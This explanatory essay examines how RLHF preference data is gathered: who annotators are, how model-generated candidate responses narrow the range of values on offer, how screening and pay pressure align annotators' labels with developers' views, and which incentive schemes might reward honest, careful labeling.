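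Lived experience is the hardest basis for recruitment to define. Members of marginalized groups notice harms that others miss and can sometimes combine an insider's view with an outsider's, as González Barman and colleagues point out. Munir and colleagues tested whether recruiting such people changes the labels. They hired 104 annotators in the United States and Canada. Half had direct experience of the subject and half, according to their profiles, did not. For posts about gender and sexuality, for example, the annotators without experience were heterosexual men. Each person rated ten posts about immigration, religion or gender on a scale from 1 (not harmful) to 5 (clearly harmful). The posts contained no slurs and looked like ordinary comment on policy or culture, and the researchers had written them so that people with and without experience might read them differently.

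Annotators with relevant experience felt the posts had more to do with them, but didn't rate the posts as significantly more harmful. A sample of this size could miss a moderate difference, and seven of the 52 people hired for their lack of experience reported having some, which weakened the comparison.

Asking people to think about their experience had a clearer effect. Before rating anything, 60 of the 104 participants read a short story about a public dispute and discussed it with an AI interviewer for about five turns. A language model turned their answers into a first-person account, which they could reread while rating. Their average harm rating was 3.12, compared with 2.78 for the other 44. Their ratings were also more spread out, with an entropy of 2.05 compared with 1.88. Entropy runs from 0 when everyone agrees to 2.32 when all five options are chosen equally often.

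In a subsample of written explanations, 51 percent of those by people who had talked to the interviewer drew on the writer's own position or knowledge, compared with 21 percent of the rest. The increase was largest among people hired for their lack of relevant experience, who often drew on something the recruiters hadn't asked about. For instance, some heterosexual men drew on their class or the region where they grew up when judging the posts about gender.

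Munir and colleagues conclude that a person's social position works less like a fixed trait than like a state that a task can activate. The extra spread in ratings does not quite prove this. An interviewer who prompts each person to recall a different memory could make their ratings diverge temporarily without revealing any lasting difference between them. Asking the same people again some weeks later would help distinguish the two explanations. The researchers regard their effects as an upper limit because they picked posts that were likely to divide people. Developers who hire people for their experience may gain little if the task gives those people no reason to use it. The interview made the typical session about eight minutes longer.

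### What the models leave out

Even a perfect panel can choose only from the responses it is shown. PRISM, a dataset that Kirk and colleagues published in 2024, illustrates the problem well because its recruitment was so much better than that of earlier datasets. Anthropic's earlier HH dataset had 169,352 comparisons from only 115 annotators, 28 of whom did most of the work. PRISM had 27,172 comparisons from 1,500 people, who talked to models about subjects related to their values, and it included US and British subsets balanced on age, gender and ethnicity. Its responses came from 21 language models, which seemed to guarantee variety.

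Zhang and colleagues gave the same everyday prompts to people and models to find out whether models differ as much as people do. The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 adults in each of five countries, representative in age, gender, education and region. Each person saw 20 of 60 prompts and chose among four responses to each. One response was the default answer from Meta's Llama 3.3. The researchers selected the other three so that two expressed opposite values and one was balanced.

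Most of the prompts used one of two value dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values, such as religion, family ties and deference to authority, to secular-rational values, such as reason and individual choice. The other runs from survival values, which prioritize economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which prioritize autonomy, diversity and a say in decisions. Each person scored 0 for a traditional or survival response, 0.5 for a balanced one and 1 for a secular-rational or self-expression one, and their average score on each dimension was their position on it.

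In every country the typical person was close to balanced, but substantial numbers leaned toward each combination of values. The 21 models did not show this range. Each wrote its own answers to the prompts, and GPT-4o judged whether these were more traditional or more secular than the balanced response, and whether they were more oriented toward survival or self-expression. In English, nearly all the models leaned toward secular-rational and self-expression values. Zhang and colleagues took the lowest model score on each dimension and found that only 41 percent of people scored at least that high on both. The other 59 percent were more traditional than every model, more oriented toward survival than every model, or both.

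The 59 percent figure leaves out every case in which someone picked the default Llama answer, so it doesn't mean that 59 percent of people dislike what chatbots write. People picked the default 61 percent of the time in the United States, 53 in Italy, 51 in France, 45 in Brazil and 35 in India, compared with the 25 percent expected if they had chosen at random among the four responses. The researchers left it out of the main analysis because it usually resembled the secular-rational or self-expression option, which gave one side two candidates. When they put it back, preferences shifted toward self-expression, but a considerable share of people in each country still leaned toward survival values, and preferences between traditional and secular-rational values stayed balanced.

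Chance also accounts for some of the spread among people. About 14 of the 20 prompts each person saw concerned the two dimensions. If an American picked the default in 61 percent of those cases, five or six answers remained, or about three for each dimension. A person with no leaning, choosing randomly among the three curated responses, would average exactly 0.5 over three answers only 26 percent of the time. The 41 percent figure is therefore less exact than it looks. The finding that the models are uniform is more reliable, because each model answered all the prompts 20 times.

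It also matters more for training. Developers usually produce candidate responses by temperature sampling, which means running the same model several times on the same prompt with some randomness in its choice of words. The researchers sampled sets of four responses, the usual number in preference collection. Averaged across models, only 15 percent of the sets contained a response with traditional values, and only 30 percent contained one with survival values. Raising the temperature, which increases the randomness, did not reliably help. When asked "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?", GPT-4o produced four answers that all began with "Of course!" and differed a little in wording but hardly at all in their attitude to procrastination.

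Drawing more responses is an inefficient way to include a traditional one. If four independent responses include at least one traditional response 15 percent of the time, each has about a 4 percent chance of being traditional, assuming the chance is the same for every prompt and model. To have a 60 percent chance of including one, the developer would need 23 responses per prompt, more than any annotator would read carefully.

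Other languages were a partial exception. In Hindi, some models shifted toward traditional and survival values. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers might use this shift by generating responses in one language and translating them into another, but they didn't test the idea.

### Negatively correlated sampling

Their own solution is to make the candidates depend on one another. Two draws are negatively correlated if getting one kind of response makes another of the same kind less likely, as when a card player who has drawn one ace has fewer left to draw. The procedure needs only one model:

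1. The developer gives the model the user's prompt together with an instruction to write four responses "that represent diverse values," with a marker at the start of each.
2. The model writes all four in one go. By the time it starts on the second, the first is already part of its context, so a secular first response makes a different second one more likely.
3. The developer splits the text at the markers, so that each response stands alone. For the published dataset, the instruction also ruled out opening phrases such as "As a X," which would have labeled the perspective.
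4. The annotator chooses among the four as usual.

For the user who was procrastinating, GPT-4o now wrote four different replies. One treated the pause as a need for rest or company, another offered to talk through the task, a third recommended starting with five minutes of work, and the last praised slowing down for its own sake. People with different attitudes to work could now express them in their feedback. Across the models, the share of sets with a response expressing traditional values rose from 15 to 60 percent, and the share with one expressing survival values rose from 30 to 53 percent, although the instruction mentioned neither. Many sets still lacked one or the other.

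Zhang and colleagues then tested whether this made preferences easier to learn. They took the opening prompts from PRISM and built three sets of candidate responses: some from one Llama model by ordinary sampling, PRISM's originals from 21 models, and some from one Llama model by negatively correlated sampling. GPT-4o played an annotator who always favors one kind of value. The researchers adapted two Llama models to each set by four methods and had GPT-4o compare the results with the unadapted models. A win rate of 50 percent means that the model had learned nothing about the value.

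The table gives win rates, in percent, for the larger model, which has 70 billion parameters. "Examples in the prompt" means the prompt contained ten preferred responses and the model received no training. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate preferred responses. The researchers ran direct preference optimization (DPO) and GRPO after supervised fine-tuning. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning that scores several answers to a prompt against one another.

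| Value and method | One model, ordinary sampling | 21 models, ordinary sampling | One model, negatively correlated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional: examples in the prompt | 50.5 | 51.6 | 58.5 |
| Traditional: supervised fine-tuning | 50.2 | 54.1 | 70.8 |
| Traditional: DPO | 49.8 | 52.9 | 81.6 |
| Traditional: GRPO | 61.6 | 58.9 | 79.4 |
| Survival: examples in the prompt | 43.3 | 52.3 | 53.0 |
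| Survival: supervised fine-tuning | 52.2 | 60.0 | 78.4 |
| Survival: DPO | 58.1 | 60.0 | 85.2 |
| Survival: GRPO | 57.3 | 62.2 | 88.4 |

With ordinary responses from a single model, DPO taught the model nothing about traditional values. Adding 20 more models raised the win rate by three points, while changing how one model wrote its candidates, through negatively correlated sampling, raised it by 32. This sampling also helped with values that models already favor, though less consistently. For secular-rational values, the trained models won between 55 and 70 percent of the time. Negatively correlated sampling gave the best result in 31 of 32 cases across both models, all four methods and all four values. The exception was the smaller model when it was shown examples that favored survival values.

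The DPO rows are the fairest comparison because the training settings were the same throughout for the values in the table. For GRPO, the researchers had to set the penalty for drifting from the original model separately in each run, because some models otherwise collapsed. Several models trained on PRISM's responses ended up answering "no" to almost everything. For survival values, the larger model had a penalty of 0.4 with ordinary responses and 0.05 with negatively correlated ones. The lower penalty left it freer to change, which may account for some of its gain.

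GPT-4o, rather than people, supplied the preference labels in this experiment and also judged the outcome. On comparisons that the researchers had labeled by hand, it scored 86 percent for the traditional dimension and 78 percent for the survival one. The lack of human preferences barely weakens the main finding, because the methods failed to learn even from an artificial annotator with perfectly consistent preferences whenever the candidate responses were too similar. But the experiment doesn't show whether real religious or security-minded people would be happier with the trained models.

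The two value dimensions are enough to show that ordinary sampling fails, because a method that misses such broad differences will probably miss finer ones, but they don't show that the new method succeeds in general. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this half of their case is weaker. Neither dimension captures whether someone wants blunt or gentle advice, or distinguishes a Catholic consolation from a Hindu one. The same model also writes every candidate, so an annotator with traditional values chooses a model's idea of a traditional answer, which may be a caricature. In an earlier exploratory study with about 200 people per country, the researchers let participants write the response they would have wanted. That would expose a caricature, but it takes far more of each person's time.

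### The Community Alignment dataset

Zhang and colleagues used the method to collect *Community Alignment*, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 annotators. It is the largest open dataset of its kind, and 66 percent of the comparisons are in languages other than English.

| | HH | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Annotators | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
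| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| People in balanced subsets | None | 473 (US, UK) | 2,215 (five countries) |
| Median comparisons per annotator | Unknown | 19 | 67 |
| Annotators per prompt | 1 | 1 | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts |

In each round of a conversation, annotators chose among four responses. All four were negatively correlated, except in the first round, when one was a default response. Annotators explained their choice in 44 percent of comparisons. The team instructed them to follow their own opinions, and removed more than 350 people who repeatedly failed attention tests or other quality checks.

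The prompts with ten or more annotators are the most useful addition for studying disagreement. In HH and PRISM, a single person judged each prompt, so nobody can tell from the data whether others would have chosen differently. Ten annotators are enough to reveal a division but too few to measure it well. If the population splits 60 to 40 between two responses, the share among ten annotators will typically be off by about 15 percentage points, which is enough to make a clear majority look like a tie.

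## Why feedback providers reproduce the developer's preferences

A diverse group of annotators can choose among diverse responses and still produce uniform labels if each annotator reports what the developer seems to want. This can happen without anyone lying, because annotators have to pass an entrance test, follow a rulebook, ask a supervisor about hard cases and keep their jobs, all of which give them reasons to judge as the developer would.

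OpenAI published an unusually detailed account of such an operation for InstructGPT, the direct predecessor of ChatGPT. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) write that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study." They also name other influences, including the labelers' views and the customers who wrote most of the prompts.

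### The entrance test

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and the vendor Scale AI. Applicants went through four checks:

1. They flagged sensitive content, meaning anything that could provoke strong negative feelings, and the researchers compared these flags with their own.
2. They ranked several answers to the same prompt, and the researchers again compared the results with their own.
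3. They wrote answers to sensitive prompts, which the researchers graded from 1 to 7.
4. They said for which topics or cultural groups they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech.

The researchers made the final choice by judgment, with soft cutoffs of 75 percent agreement on the flags and rankings and a grade of 6 for the written answers. The cutoff for rankings was high, given that researchers in an earlier summarization project that Ouyang and colleagues cite agreed with one another only 73 percent of the time. If the InstructGPT researchers disagreed as often, some of them might also have fallen below the cutoff.

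The team wanted people who were sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups. It couldn't hire by demographics for legal reasons, so it relied on applicants' self-assessments. But the researchers' own labels still defined which content counted as sensitive, so an applicant would have lost points for flagging an insult to their own community that the researchers hadn't recognized.

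The successful applicants came from many countries. Of the 19 who answered an anonymous survey, 22 percent were Filipino, 22 percent Bangladeshi and 17 percent American. About three-quarters were under 35, and roughly nine in ten had a university degree. An international workforce can still give a narrow range of answers if everyone had to agree with the same researchers to be hired.

Later surveys present this kind of screening as ordinary quality control. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) attributes some low-quality feedback to labelers whose judgments don't match researchers' intentions, and gives OpenAI's screening as a way to address this. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) describes how developers score labelers on their agreement with experts and keep only the high scorers.

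### How a test shrinks a minority

Suppose applicants answer 20 questions with gold labels and need 15 matches, which is the same 75 percent. If an applicant shares the developer's view on each question with probability p, the chance of passing is

P(pass) = Σ C(20, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(20−k), summed over k from 15 to 20

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose which k answers match. Someone who shares the developer's view 85 percent of the time passes with a probability of 93 percent. At 65 percent, the probability falls to 25 percent.

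Suppose 1,000 people apply. Of these, 700 belong to a group that matches the developer 85 percent of the time, and 300 to a group that matches 65 percent of the time. About 653 people from the larger group pass and 74 from the smaller one, so the smaller group falls from 30 percent of applicants to 10 percent of the pool, though nobody intended to exclude it. The groups differ by 20 points in agreement but nearly fourfold in pass rate because the cutoff of 15 matches lies between their averages of 17 and 13.

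The developer could lower the pass mark to 12, which would bring the smaller group back up to about 25 percent of the pool. But if each question has two possible answers, a quarter of the people who guess at random would also pass, compared with 2 percent at the original mark.

All of this assumes that applicants answer sincerely. If members of the smaller group instead guess the gold label, and are right 85 percent of the time, their chance of passing rises from 25 to 93 percent. The group would then make up 30 percent of the pool, and a report on the annotators' backgrounds would show it as well represented, but the labels would contain almost none of the group's own opinions.

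### Instructions and worked cases

New annotators then learn the developer's standards in more detail. Coyne notes that the instructions for a 2019 OpenAI project came with about 100 comparisons that the researchers had already judged. The InstructGPT instructions defined "helpful," "truthful" and "harmless" and gave examples of each.

Most of the examples are uncontroversial. Answers should not claim that Hillary Clinton has been to prison or assume that "football" means American football. Others involve more judgment, including two that González Barman and colleagues quote from OpenAI's instruction sheet. A sentence saying that most home-made bombs are pressure cookers filled with explosive counts as highly harmful, and one saying that Stalin had good reason to believe his enemies were plotting against him counts as potentially harmful. A historian might object to the second sentence, defend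 it or ask for the context, but an annotator who has seen the official answer will probably rate similar claims the same way.

The instructions also ranked the values. When the contractors labeled training data, they put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluations, the researchers told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. The labels therefore can't show which of these values the contractors themselves thought most important.

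InstructGPT tended to hedge on simple questions. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that there was no way to predict this accurately. Ouyang and colleagues had told labelers to reward "epistemic humility," meaning honesty about uncertainty, and they suspect the model hedged because the reward model picked up this preference from the labels. They did not test this explanation, but it shows how a developer's general preference could reach users through annotators who were just following instructions.

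### The channel for hard cases

When the instructions left a case unclear, InstructGPT's labelers could ask the researchers about it in a shared chat room. The researchers kept the labeling team small partly to make this communication easier.

Suppose 24 of 40 annotators would accept a chatbot's joke about a religion and 16 would reject it. One of them asks about the joke in a chat room shared with the researchers, and a researcher answers that it is fine. If all the annotators follow this answer, they will label similar jokes unanimously, and the labels won't show that the team was split. Annotators mostly ask about cases that seem debatable, so such answers remove disagreement from the labels where it would have been most informative.

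### Hidden tests, ratings and pay

Developers and vendors can also mix gold questions into everyday work to check whether annotators are still paying attention. If annotators can't tell which questions are tests, their safest strategy is to guess the developer's answer to every question, not just the tests.

Removing people who fail later tests also worsens the entrance test's effect. If the 727 people who passed take a similar test months later, and again answer sincerely, about 609 of the 653 from the larger group will remain, but only 18 of the 74 from the smaller one. The smaller group's share falls from 30 percent of applicants to 10 percent after the first test and 3 percent after the second.

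Annotators feel more pressure to match the developer's preferences when they badly need the work. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026) is a thematic review of 346 papers on data annotation, published from 2020 to 2025 in seven academic venues. It reports that in the Global South, the threat of non-payment pushes workers to suppress their own cultural views and guess "what the requester wants." The review calls this behavior performative alignment.

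The review also describes workers who give quick, generic answers because they are paid for speed. It illustrates the effect of ratings with an example from other platform work, where women who drive or deliver for apps put up with harassment to avoid bad ratings from customers. The comparison is loose because annotators rarely meet the people who rate them, but in both cases workers may stay silent to protect future income.

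This research shows that the pressure exists and how it works, but not how common it is, because a thematic review collects descriptions rather than measuring a representative sample of workers. The search terms also included "invisible work" and "epistemic justice," which may have brought in more papers by critics of the industry. The reviewers report that volunteers often label specialized data more accurately than paid workers do, and attribute this to the volunteers' interest in the work. But volunteers may also know more about the subject, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pay.

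### The wish to please

Some annotators would lean toward the developer's answer even if their income didn't depend on it. Study participants often look for clues about what the researcher hopes to find, and some try to supply it. Psychologists call these clues demand characteristics. Annotators see many of them, including the worked examples, the tone of replies in the chat room and the company's name at the top of the page.

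Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their labelers' preferences depended partly on the instructions, who gave them, and the fact that they came as part of a paid job. In a satisfaction survey with 19 respondents, labelers generally said they enjoyed the task, thought the pay was fair, and found the researchers helpful and communicative. Labelers may adopt researchers' standards more readily when they like the researchers.

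A developer could measure the effect by randomly splitting annotators into two groups, giving each group a different hint about which style the developer prefers, and comparing their labels for the same responses. Repeating the test with volunteers would help distinguish a wish to please from a fear of losing work.

### How much the InstructGPT labelers agreed

The InstructGPT labelers agreed with one another 72.6 percent of the time. They would have agreed nearly all the time if these pressures had given them exactly the researchers' preferences. OpenAI also hired more labelers from the same vendors, without screening them, to find out whether other people would like the model too. This second group agreed with one another more often, 77.3 percent of the time, and preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3 at about the same rate as the screened labelers.

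The gap is larger than the margins of error, which are about 1.5 points for each group, but it may not mean that screening failed to make people more alike. The figures measure agreement among labelers, whereas the screening selected for agreement with researchers. The unscreened group also produced no training data, so the two groups may have judged different material.

The bigger problem is that an average over all prompts is a poor measure of agreement on values. Only about 8 percent of the reward model's training prompts asked for opinionated content, and about 1 percent asked for a moral judgment. The rest were mostly requests for things like stories, brainstorming or answers to questions. Even if the pressures had removed every disagreement about morality, the overall agreement rate would have risen by less than one percentage point.

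In another test, the researchers divided the labelers into five groups, trained reward models on four of them, and used the models to predict the fifth group's choices. Accuracy was 69.6 percent, compared with 72.4 percent for labelers whose data the models were trained on. The labelers' preferences were therefore similar enough to predict one another's, but this could be because of the screening, the shared instructions or the everyday prompts. To save money, the researchers had only one labeler judge most comparisons, so nobody can use the training data to check how the labelers divided on moral questions.

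### Anthropic's operation in 2022

Anthropic gave its annotators much more freedom. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) explain that they did not try to define "helpful" and "harmless" and mostly let workers interpret the words for themselves. They hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would be as useful as a smaller dataset with stricter checks.

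The researchers invited experienced US workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk to hold conversations with a model and choose between two responses at each turn. Roughly 20 people produced about 80 percent of the early data. The researchers read their conversations and kept working with those whose writing was sophisticated and varied, because they expected good writers to judge answers well too. They later hired others through Upwork and vetted them similarly. They banned a few people for very poor work but removed nobody for disagreeing with them.

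When the researchers later judged about 320 of the comparisons themselves, they agreed with the workers about 63 percent of the time, while chance would give 50 percent. Bai and colleagues call this agreement poor, though they suspect the sample was unusually difficult. The 63 percent figure isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's 73 percent, which measures agreement between labelers.

The data was useful despite the low agreement. A preference model trained on the workers' choices picked the better answer in 86 percent of the test comparisons Anthropic had earlier written for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, compared with an average of 75 percent for people in a separate evaluation. In all three of its confident mistakes, the model preferred a thorough but misleading answer to one that admitted ignorance. The workers often made a similar error by choosing responses with web links that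 didn't work, even though the researchers had told them that "lying isn't helpful." Anthropic hadn't expected them to do much fact-checking. These results suggest that workers who are free to apply their own values may still need help with facts.

Anthropic's approach also narrowed the range of opinion. Selecting workers for sophisticated writing may favor people who write like researchers. The team also tried workers from outside the United States and found their data considerably worse, but based this on spot-checks rather than a systematic study. Even when workers are free to use their own judgment, about 20 of them are too few to represent a country.

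It is also unclear how far the researchers influenced individual judgments. Coyne says the researchers kept a channel on the messaging service Slack to discuss hard cases, which would have mixed their views with the workers'. Bai and colleagues, when describing recruitment, say they used the channel to ensure fair pay and hear about problems.

### Practice in 2025 and 2026

Developers of leading models say little about how they currently manage annotators, and Coyne's 2026 analysis still relies on the 2022 papers for OpenAI and Anthropic. Recent public datasets use both approaches. NVIDIA's team discarded outlying verdicts from HelpSteer3-Preference, so annotators who differed from the others lost influence even without a gold label to compare against. Meta's team asked its Community Alignment annotators for their own opinions. Neither dataset shows what the largest developers do when they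 label data for their own products.

One newer pressure comes from AI models that suggest labels. *The Consensus Trap* describes a shift from people writing labels to people checking these suggestions. Workers are more likely to confirm a plausible suggestion than to do the extra work of disagreeing. If the suggestions come from the developer's own model, annotators may pass the developer's earlier preferences back into training while appearing to check the labels independently.

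### Why developers use gold labels

Developers have good reasons to want some uniformity among annotators. If each annotator applies a different standard of harm, the reward model learns a mixture of standards that matches no one's policy, and a chatbot trained with it may refuse a request that it answers when the user changes a few words. Users then can't learn what to expect from the chatbot, nor can the developer explain its behavior.

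Some rules should not depend on who is labeling. If a developer has decided that its chatbot must never help anyone make a nerve agent, it does not need to take into account an annotator's high rating of such help. Legal exposure gives developers another reason to set rules themselves, since a regulator investigating dangerous medical advice is more likely to blame the company than an anonymous contractor. OpenAI shows this kind of concern when it instructs labelers to be especially careful with loan applications, therapy, and medical or legal advice.

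Gold labels also catch people who click at random, which matters when a company pays for thousands of judgments that it will never read. These are all arguments for what Coyne calls extension, where annotators apply the developer's judgment. They justify testing whether someone can recognize a dangerous dose, but not using the same test to choose who judges which words of comfort are best.

### Gold labels for facts only

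A developer could use gold labels only for questions with a correct answer. Suppose everyone in the earlier example matches the gold label on 90 percent of factual questions, and the two groups differ only on questions about values. On a test of 20 factual questions with a pass mark of 15, 99 percent of each group would pass, so the smaller group would keep its 30 percent share. Someone guessing at random between two answers would still pass only 2 percent of the time.

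Anthropic's experience gives this idea some indirect support, because its workers' known errors concerned false or unverified information. But a direct test would have to compare the labels from two pools of workers, one screened on facts alone and the other on facts and values.

Factual questions can be hard to separate from value judgments. Whether Hillary Clinton has been to prison is a matter of fact, but whether it is harmful to say that Stalin had good reason to suspect his enemies depends partly on history and partly on what a reader might take the sentence to excuse. Someone who labels the second question factual can bring a value judgment back into the test without noticing. A cautious developer would use such a question only after people with different politics had agreed on the answer. For everything else, the developer can check whether annotators are paying attention, for example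 by asking them to pick a stated option.

### Asking for the annotator's own view

The simplest remedy is to tell annotators that the developer wants their own opinions. Zhang and colleagues did this for Community Alignment, and a developer could go further by telling annotators not to consider what the company might value. Röttger and colleagues' hate speech experiment showed how much instructions matter, but it did not test whether asking annotators to be candid overcomes their wish to please the company paying them.

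Annotators also have to believe that the developer wants their personal opinions. If a developer asks for personal opinions but removes people who disagree with its gold labels, experienced workers will try to match the labels. To be believed, the developer would have to guarantee pay and future work whatever opinions annotators give, or use a payment rule designed to reward honesty.

González Barman and colleagues seek balance across the whole group of annotators rather than within each one, and they expect this to make feedback more honest and consistent. They also suggest letting annotators write comments or new answers, so that people can express views the developer hadn't thought of. They haven't tested these proposals. Annotators who are assigned a liberal or conservative side, as they suggest, may perform a stereotype. Asking liberals and conservatives for their own opinions would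 avoid this.

### Independent panels

González Barman and colleagues want a varied panel to write the guidelines and oversee the annotators' work. Its membership criteria would start with obvious ones, such as age, gender, religion, education and nationality, and expand as marginalized groups and other stakeholders pointed out omissions. The panel would need a mediator, because members with more status could otherwise dominate the discussion. The proposal draws on the experience of ethics panels, but its effect on annotators' labels has not been tested.

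Oversight may be the more valuable half of the proposal. When an annotator keeps departing from the guidelines, someone has to decide whether the annotator is making mistakes or has values the guidelines omit. A developer's staff will tend to see mistakes, especially if the annotator disagrees with them. A varied panel has a better chance of recognizing a difference in values, but only if it can see the disputed answers and stop the removal.

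If a panel only replaced the gold labels with its own, the test would be scored the same way and would favor people who think like the panel instead of people who think like the developer. That may be fairer, but a developer who wants to know how much the public disagrees still has to keep questions about values out of the test.

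## Paying for honest answers when no answer is correct

If a developer drops gold labels (known correct answers) for questions about values, an annotator who reads both responses earns no more than one who clicks at random, which is faster. The developer needs a way to reward effort without rewarding a particular opinion.

Annotators can fail to report their real preferences in three ways. Suppose they are comparing a secular and a religious reply to someone who is grieving. Careless annotators pick one without reading. Conformists prefer the religious reply but pick the secular one because they expect most people to. Exaggerators prefer the religious reply only slightly, but pick it every time to make the model favor such replies. A payment scheme that stops one of these behaviors can have no effect on the others or make them worse.

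### Why paying for agreement fails

An obvious scheme is to pay annotators whenever they give the same answer as another annotator chosen at random. This discourages random clicking. If 90 percent of people prefer response A, someone who reads the responses and prefers A gets paid nine times in ten, while a random clicker gets paid half the time.

Suppose annotators earn 10 cents each time their answer matches that of another annotator picked at random, and they expect 70 percent of the others to choose A. Someone who prefers B would be paid 30 percent of the time for answering honestly and 70 percent of the time for choosing A. Conforming therefore earns four cents more per question, and raising the payment widens that gap. If everyone who prefers B works this out, all the annotators choose A, they all get paid, and the labels show a unanimous preference that doesn't exist.

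### The Bayesian truth serum

Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, proposed rewarding answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. Each respondent gives an answer and also estimates what share of the others will give each answer. The score for giving answer k is

log(x_k / y_k)

where x_k is the share of respondents who gave that answer and y_k is the average prediction of that share. (The average is a geometric mean.) If 30 percent choose B and the average prediction was 20 percent, everyone who chose B scores log(0.30/0.20), about 0.41. Everyone who chose A scores log(0.70/0.80), about −0.13. B does well here because people underestimated it. If they had predicted 40 percent, B would have scored −0.29. Respondents also earn a separate score for accurate predictions, which gives them a reason to predict carefully.

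The method relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence about everyone else's. Suppose everyone knows that either 20 or 40 percent of people prefer B, and thinks the two equally likely. Someone who prefers B has one piece of evidence for the higher figure, namely herself. By Bayes' rule, she gives it a probability of two-thirds and expects 33 percent of people to prefer B. Someone who prefers A expects 29 percent. The average prediction falls between the two, so she expects B to be more common than people predict. If everyone else answers and predicts honestly, the scores are:

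| Share who prefer B | Score for answering B | Score for answering A |
|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | −0.39 | 0.13 |
| 40 percent | 0.27 | −0.15 |

Given her beliefs, she can expect to earn about 0.05 for answering B, her honest answer, and −0.06 for answering A, so she does better by being honest even though she is sure that she holds the minority view. If the developer had paid for agreement instead, she would have expected to match 33 percent of the time by answering honestly and 67 percent of the time by conforming. Answering by coin flip would earn her about zero, so the method also gives her some reason to read the responses.

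Prelec's method relies on strong assumptions. *Collective Revelation*, a paper on a related method, explains that methods of this kind treat each person's taste as an independent random event, like a coin toss that decides between red and white wine. The respondents must all know the distribution of those events, but the researcher need not. Prelec's method also needs many respondents, and honesty is each person's best choice only if the others are honest too.

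Disagreements about values can easily break the assumption of shared knowledge. Religious and secular people may have different ideas of what the public believes. If secular annotators greatly overestimate how many people want a religious reply, the average prediction will be too high, and religious annotators will lose money by answering honestly.

### What trials have found

*Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* tested the method mainly by asking people which brand names and scientific terms they recognized. One-third of the items were invented. The scoring heavily penalized people who claimed to recognize these, and paying participants by their scores made them more truthful. The invented items let the researchers catch false claims, but no such check exists for someone who says she prefers a secular condolence. The trial shows that the payments can discourage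 people from overstating what they know, but hiding an unpopular opinion is a different temptation.

Prelec and two colleagues later used a similar idea to combine answers, choosing the one that was more popular than people predicted. MIT News reported that this method made 21.3 percent fewer errors than majority voting across subjects including state capitals, dermatologists' diagnoses and art prices. People's predictions therefore contain useful information that majority voting leaves out. But these questions had correct answers, and the study was about how to combine answers, not how to pay for them.

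For preference labels, the method would require annotators to predict how others will answer every comparison. It would also require many annotators per question, while even the best-covered prompts in Community Alignment have only about ten. Suppose 30 percent of people prefer B, annotators predict 20 percent on average, and ten annotators answer. Someone who honestly chooses B will score zero or less about 20 percent of the time, because too few of the other nine happen to share her view. Researchers have designed versions for small groups, but annotators would still have to trust a formula that few of them could check.

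Annotators who can talk to one another can also cheat. In the example where 30 percent choose B and everyone predicts 20 percent, suppose the B supporters agree to predict 5 percent instead. This lowers the average prediction to 13 percent and doubles the score for B from 0.41 to 0.82. Their less accurate predictions lower each supporter's total score by about 0.30 if both scores count equally, leaving a net gain of 0.12.

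### Paying for care instead of opinions

A developer could pay annotators only for care, without testing their honesty. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) model this as a contract between a company and an annotator. The annotator chooses η, the share of items to treat carefully. On those items the labels reflect real preferences, and on the rest the annotator flips a coin. More care takes more effort, and the company can't observe η. It can't infer η from the finished model either, because training mixes the labels of many annotators with other data.

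Instead, the company checks n items and sees whether each one passes. The chance of a pass is

P(pass) = (1 + cη) / 2

where c measures how informative the check is. If c is zero, careful and careless annotators both pass half the time.

One check compares the annotator's label with an expert's. This works when the better response is obvious. If careful annotators and experts each choose it 95 percent of the time, c is 0.81, and a fully careful annotator passes about 90 percent of the time. If both groups split 60 to 40, c falls to 0.04, and the same annotator passes 52 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for someone flipping a coin. An expert would have to check about 6,800 items to tell the careful annotator from the coin flipper with a 5 percent risk of error either way.

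Real datasets mix close and clear comparisons. On three of the four public datasets that Liu and colleagues examined, a company would still have to check between 100 and 500 items per annotator, even under optimistic assumptions. If an annotator labels 1,000 comparisons a week, the company would have to check a few hundred every week. A company that could afford this could hire the experts to do the labeling instead, but it would then need a way to check their work.

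Liu and colleagues prefer to show annotators some items twice and check whether their answers match. In their main simulations, the answers match 99 percent of the time for a fully careful annotator and 89 percent of the time for one who is careful with only 80 percent of items. If the company repeats 50 items and requires 48 matches, the first annotator passes about 99 percent of the time and the second about 8 percent.

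This check suits pluralistic alignment because it never compares annotators with anyone else, so someone with a rare opinion passes as easily as someone with a common one. But it catches only random answers. An annotator who always picks the longer response, or whatever the developer seems to want, passes every time. The check can also penalize people who are honestly uncertain, since someone who is torn and would choose the secular reply six times out of ten gives matching answers only 52 percent of the time. Developers would do better to repeat items on which they expect most people to have a firm view, whichever view it is.

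### One bonus or many small ones

The company then has to decide how pay depends on the checks. It could add a single bonus to the base wage if enough items pass, or use linear pay, in which every item that passes earns the same small amount. Liu and colleagues compare both with an ideal in which the company can see exactly how careful the annotator is. Both fall short because luck affects the checks, and annotators who dislike risk want extra pay for taking it on.

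As the number of checked items n grows, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/n under linear pay but only to 1/√(n log n) under a single bonus. Going from 100 to 400 items cuts it to about 25 percent of its earlier size under linear pay and about 44 percent under a bonus. A single bonus is less efficient because it rewards extra care mainly near the cutoff. Someone well above the cutoff gains almost nothing by trying harder, and someone well below it may give up. The researchers also prove that no other contract improves on the 1/n rate.

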